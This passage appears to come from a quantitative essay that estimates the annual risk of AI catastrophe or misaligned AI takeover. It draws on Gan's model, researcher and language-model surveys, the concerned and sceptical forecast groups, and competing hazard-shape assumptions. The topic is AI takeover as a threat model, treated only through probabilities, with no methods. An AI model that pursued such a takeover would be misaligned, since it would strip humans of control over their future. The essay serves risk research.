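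Slowing down is useful if safety research is productive. Gan considers a rule that reserves a quarter of a lab's computing power for safety research and leaves only 7.7% for improving capabilities. The rule lowers the risk by nearly 59 percentage points if safety research works as well as the main scenario assumes, but raises it by 5.4 points if the research achieves nothing.

The even split between state and step hazard is an assumption, and it affects the risk after the takeoff, when only the state hazard remains. On Gan's full-speed path, the total hazard rises from 0.0047 a month at the start to 1.2 a month at the end, when half of it, 0.6 a month, is state hazard. If that state hazard then stayed constant, a surviving world would have less than a one in 1,000 chance of lasting another year.

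Gan avoids this in the main scenario by assuming that the danger ends with the takeoff, perhaps because an AI still under human control can help to align its successors. In two variations the danger continues, but safety research keeps lowering it by 8.3% a month, which over a century would reduce any starting hazard by a factor of more than 10^40. The model therefore gives a surviving world almost no hazard in year 100, but only because Gan assumed that the danger would either end or steadily decline, and a risk of 7.4% a month during takeoff is not evidence for either assumption.

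Gan also quotes a lower estimate from the forecasting group Samotsvety, which in 2022 put the chance of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100 at 25%. If the annual risk is constant, that is 0.37% a year. If all the risk falls within an 18-month takeoff, it is about 17% a year during the takeoff and zero at all other times.

### Surveys without a time limit

For most surveys of AI researchers, we also have to guess the period. In 2023, 1,321 researchers gave their probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", which is almost the same as an AI catastrophe. Kauk (2026) reports in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that the median answer was 5%, the mean was 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

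The question had no time limit, so the annual risk implied by the median of 5% depends on the period the researchers had in mind. A constant hazard would be 0.51% a year if they meant the next ten years, 0.051% if they meant a century, and 0.005% if they meant 1,000 years. They may instead have been thinking of a single dangerous step, with a hazard of 5% at that step and perhaps none afterward.

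Their answers to another question can help us guess when exposure begins. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the published account of the survey, reports that researchers gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. If exposure starts then and the 5% covers the years to 2100, the hazard is zero until 2047 and about 0.1% a year afterward. But the answers also varied with the wording of the questions. The share of researchers who gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction ranged from 38% to 51%.

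Kauk asked 241 language models the same question about extinction and disempowerment, and their median answer was 10%. The middle 90% of their answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower range than among the researchers. Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating what people have written, including published surveys, and 18% of their explanations mentioned experts, polls or forecasters. Averaging the models' 10% with the researchers' 5% would therefore count some of the same opinions twice.

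### What two groups expect after a long survival

Forecasts at two horizons are more useful, because the difference between them shows what the forecasters expect in the later period. If P is the probability of catastrophe by a given date, the cumulative hazard to that date is H = −ln(1 − P), and

average hazard between two dates = (later H − earlier H) / years between them

Economists have used the same idea for other dangers. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* uses forecasts of major pandemics by 2030, 2050 and 2100 to estimate the extra annual risk during a "time of perils".

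Rosenberg and colleagues asked their concerned and sceptical participants about AI risk by 2100 and over the next 1,000 years. All the concerned participants were specialists. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters, skilled generalists who make predictions on many subjects. The table gives each group's median forecasts at the end of the project and the hazards they imply, assuming the hazard is constant within each period.

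| Group | Risk by 2100 | Risk within 1,000 years | Annual hazard to 2100 | Annual hazard after 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 20% | 40% | 0.29% | 0.031% |
| Sceptical | 0.12% | 30% | 0.0016% | 0.039% |

Before 2100, the concerned group's forecast implies an annual risk nearly 190 times the sceptics'. For a world that reaches 2101 without a catastrophe, both forecasts imply a risk of roughly 1 in 3,000 a year, with the sceptics' slightly higher. The concerned group expects the annual risk in a surviving world to fall to about a ninth of its earlier level, and the sceptics expect it to rise about 25-fold.

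This calculation has a serious weakness, because the two questions covered different events. The question about 2100 covered existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse that left the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The question about 1,000 years also covered milder outcomes, such as AI halving the human population or making people's lives very unhappy.

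Some of the sceptics' increase could therefore come from the broader question. But their hazard would still have to rise after 2100 unless fewer than about one in 19 of the outcomes counted in their 30% were existential catastrophes. For the concerned group, the broader question probably makes the later hazard look too high. Rosenberg and colleagues report that this group places most of its risk before 2100. If, for illustration, 35 of its 40 percentage points fall before 2100, the hazard afterward is about 0.009% a year.

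Neither question exactly fits the definition of AI catastrophe. An AI that took permanent control but kept a large population and a working economy would not count as an existential catastrophe in the forecasts for 2100. The medians may also come from different people. The 11 participants on each side were chosen because they disagreed, so they are not a representative sample.

The dates the participants gave help explain the two shapes. Both groups thought AI would very likely outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields of mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by a median date of 2045, while the sceptics' median was 2450. Some sceptics thought AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe harm, or that a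 long tail of tasks would still require people.

The concerned group's forecasts fit the view that the danger is temporary and comes soon. The sceptics seem to think it will come late. If all of their 30% probability falls after 2450, the annual risk from then on is about 0.06%. A safe 22nd century would not reassure the sceptics much, because they expect the most dangerous systems to arrive long after it.

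Superforecasters in an earlier tournament, in 2022, also gave low figures for this century. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* uses their answers to calculate a 0.9% chance of human extinction before 2100 from all causes except genetically engineered pandemics. That is about 0.012% a year if the annual risk is constant, and AI can account for only part of it.

### Three shapes for the next thousand years

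Sepulveda-Jimenez calculates the chance that civilization suffers an unrecoverable collapse within 1,000 years under three assumptions about the hazard, which we can compare to estimate how much its shape matters. The first assumes a time of perils, the second uses the Markov chain with competing risks mentioned earlier, and the third makes the hazard depend on how AI capabilities and people's ability to govern them develop.

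The median estimates range from about 0.01, in a version set after AI alignment, to about 0.49, in a version of the third model. If the hazard were constant, these would correspond to annual probabilities of 0.001% and 0.067%. Sepulveda-Jimenez finds that the gap between models is wider than the uncertainty within any one of them, and that almost all of the gap comes from the choice of model structure.

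The method has several strengths. It treats the unknown rates as correlated, so learning that one danger is high can raise the estimate of another. It also uses forecasts of extinction from the 2022 tournament, and tests how much the answer changes when each group of forecasters is left out in turn. But everything it includes about AI comes from assumptions and opinions. Only the natural background rate rests on history, because it comes from the limit that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculated from the long survival of *Homo sapiens*.

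Including the forecasts barely changes the estimates. One reason is that the forecasters were asked about extinction, while the models are about collapse, and nobody knows how the two are related. Suppose forecasters give extinction a 1% chance. The chance of collapse would be 1% if the two are equally likely, or 10% if collapse is ten times as likely, and we can't determine from the forecasts which is right. Technical checks on the calculation show that the computer explored the model properly, but they don't test whether the model describes the world.

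Even a reliable thousand-year figure would not determine the risk in year 1,001. A 49% chance of collapse over a thousand years could come from a steady risk of 0.067% a year, or from 0.67% a year for the first century and none afterward. These figures also cover collapse from every cause, so the part due to AI could be much smaller.

### One starting value and five assumptions

The effect of shape is clearest when every world has the same hazard now, so the final table starts each one at 0.3% a year, the concerned group's 0.29% rounded up. The other inputs are illustrative, and t is the number of safe years.

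If the hazard is constant and known, the estimate never changes. If it is constant but unknown, a gamma prior with a = 1 and b = 333 gives an estimate of 1/(333 + t) after t years without a catastrophe. In the temporary-danger model, the hazard falls by 2% of its current level each year. In the recurring-danger model, a new dangerous capability appears every 50 years on average and has a known 15% chance of causing a catastrophe soon after it arrives. The average risk is therefore 15%/50, or 0.3% a year, however long the world has survived.

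In the last case, exposed worlds become permanently secure at a rate of 2% a year, and there are no other disasters. After t years, the share of all worlds still exposed is E = exp(−0.023t), and the share that is secure is S = (0.02/0.023) × (1 − E). After 100 years, E is 10% and S is 78%, so the average hazard among surviving worlds is 0.3% × 10/88, or 0.034%.

| Assumption | Calculation | Annual hazard now | After 100 safe years | After 1,000 safe years |
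|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant known hazard | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Constant unknown hazard | 1/(333 + t) | 0.3% | 0.23% | 0.075% |
| Temporary danger | 0.3% × exp(−0.02t) | 0.3% | 0.041% | practically 0 |
| Recurring danger (average) | 15%/50 | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Secure state reached at 2% a year (average) | 0.3% × E/(E + S) | 0.3% | 0.034% | practically 0 |

Someone who started with equal credence in all five assumptions would weight each by how likely her world's survival would be if it were true. Her estimate of the annual risk would be 0.17% after 100 safe years and 0.023%, or about 1 in 4,300, after 1,000. By then she would be 83% confident that the danger had been temporary or that worlds like hers could become secure, but nearly all of the 0.023% would come from the other three assumptions.
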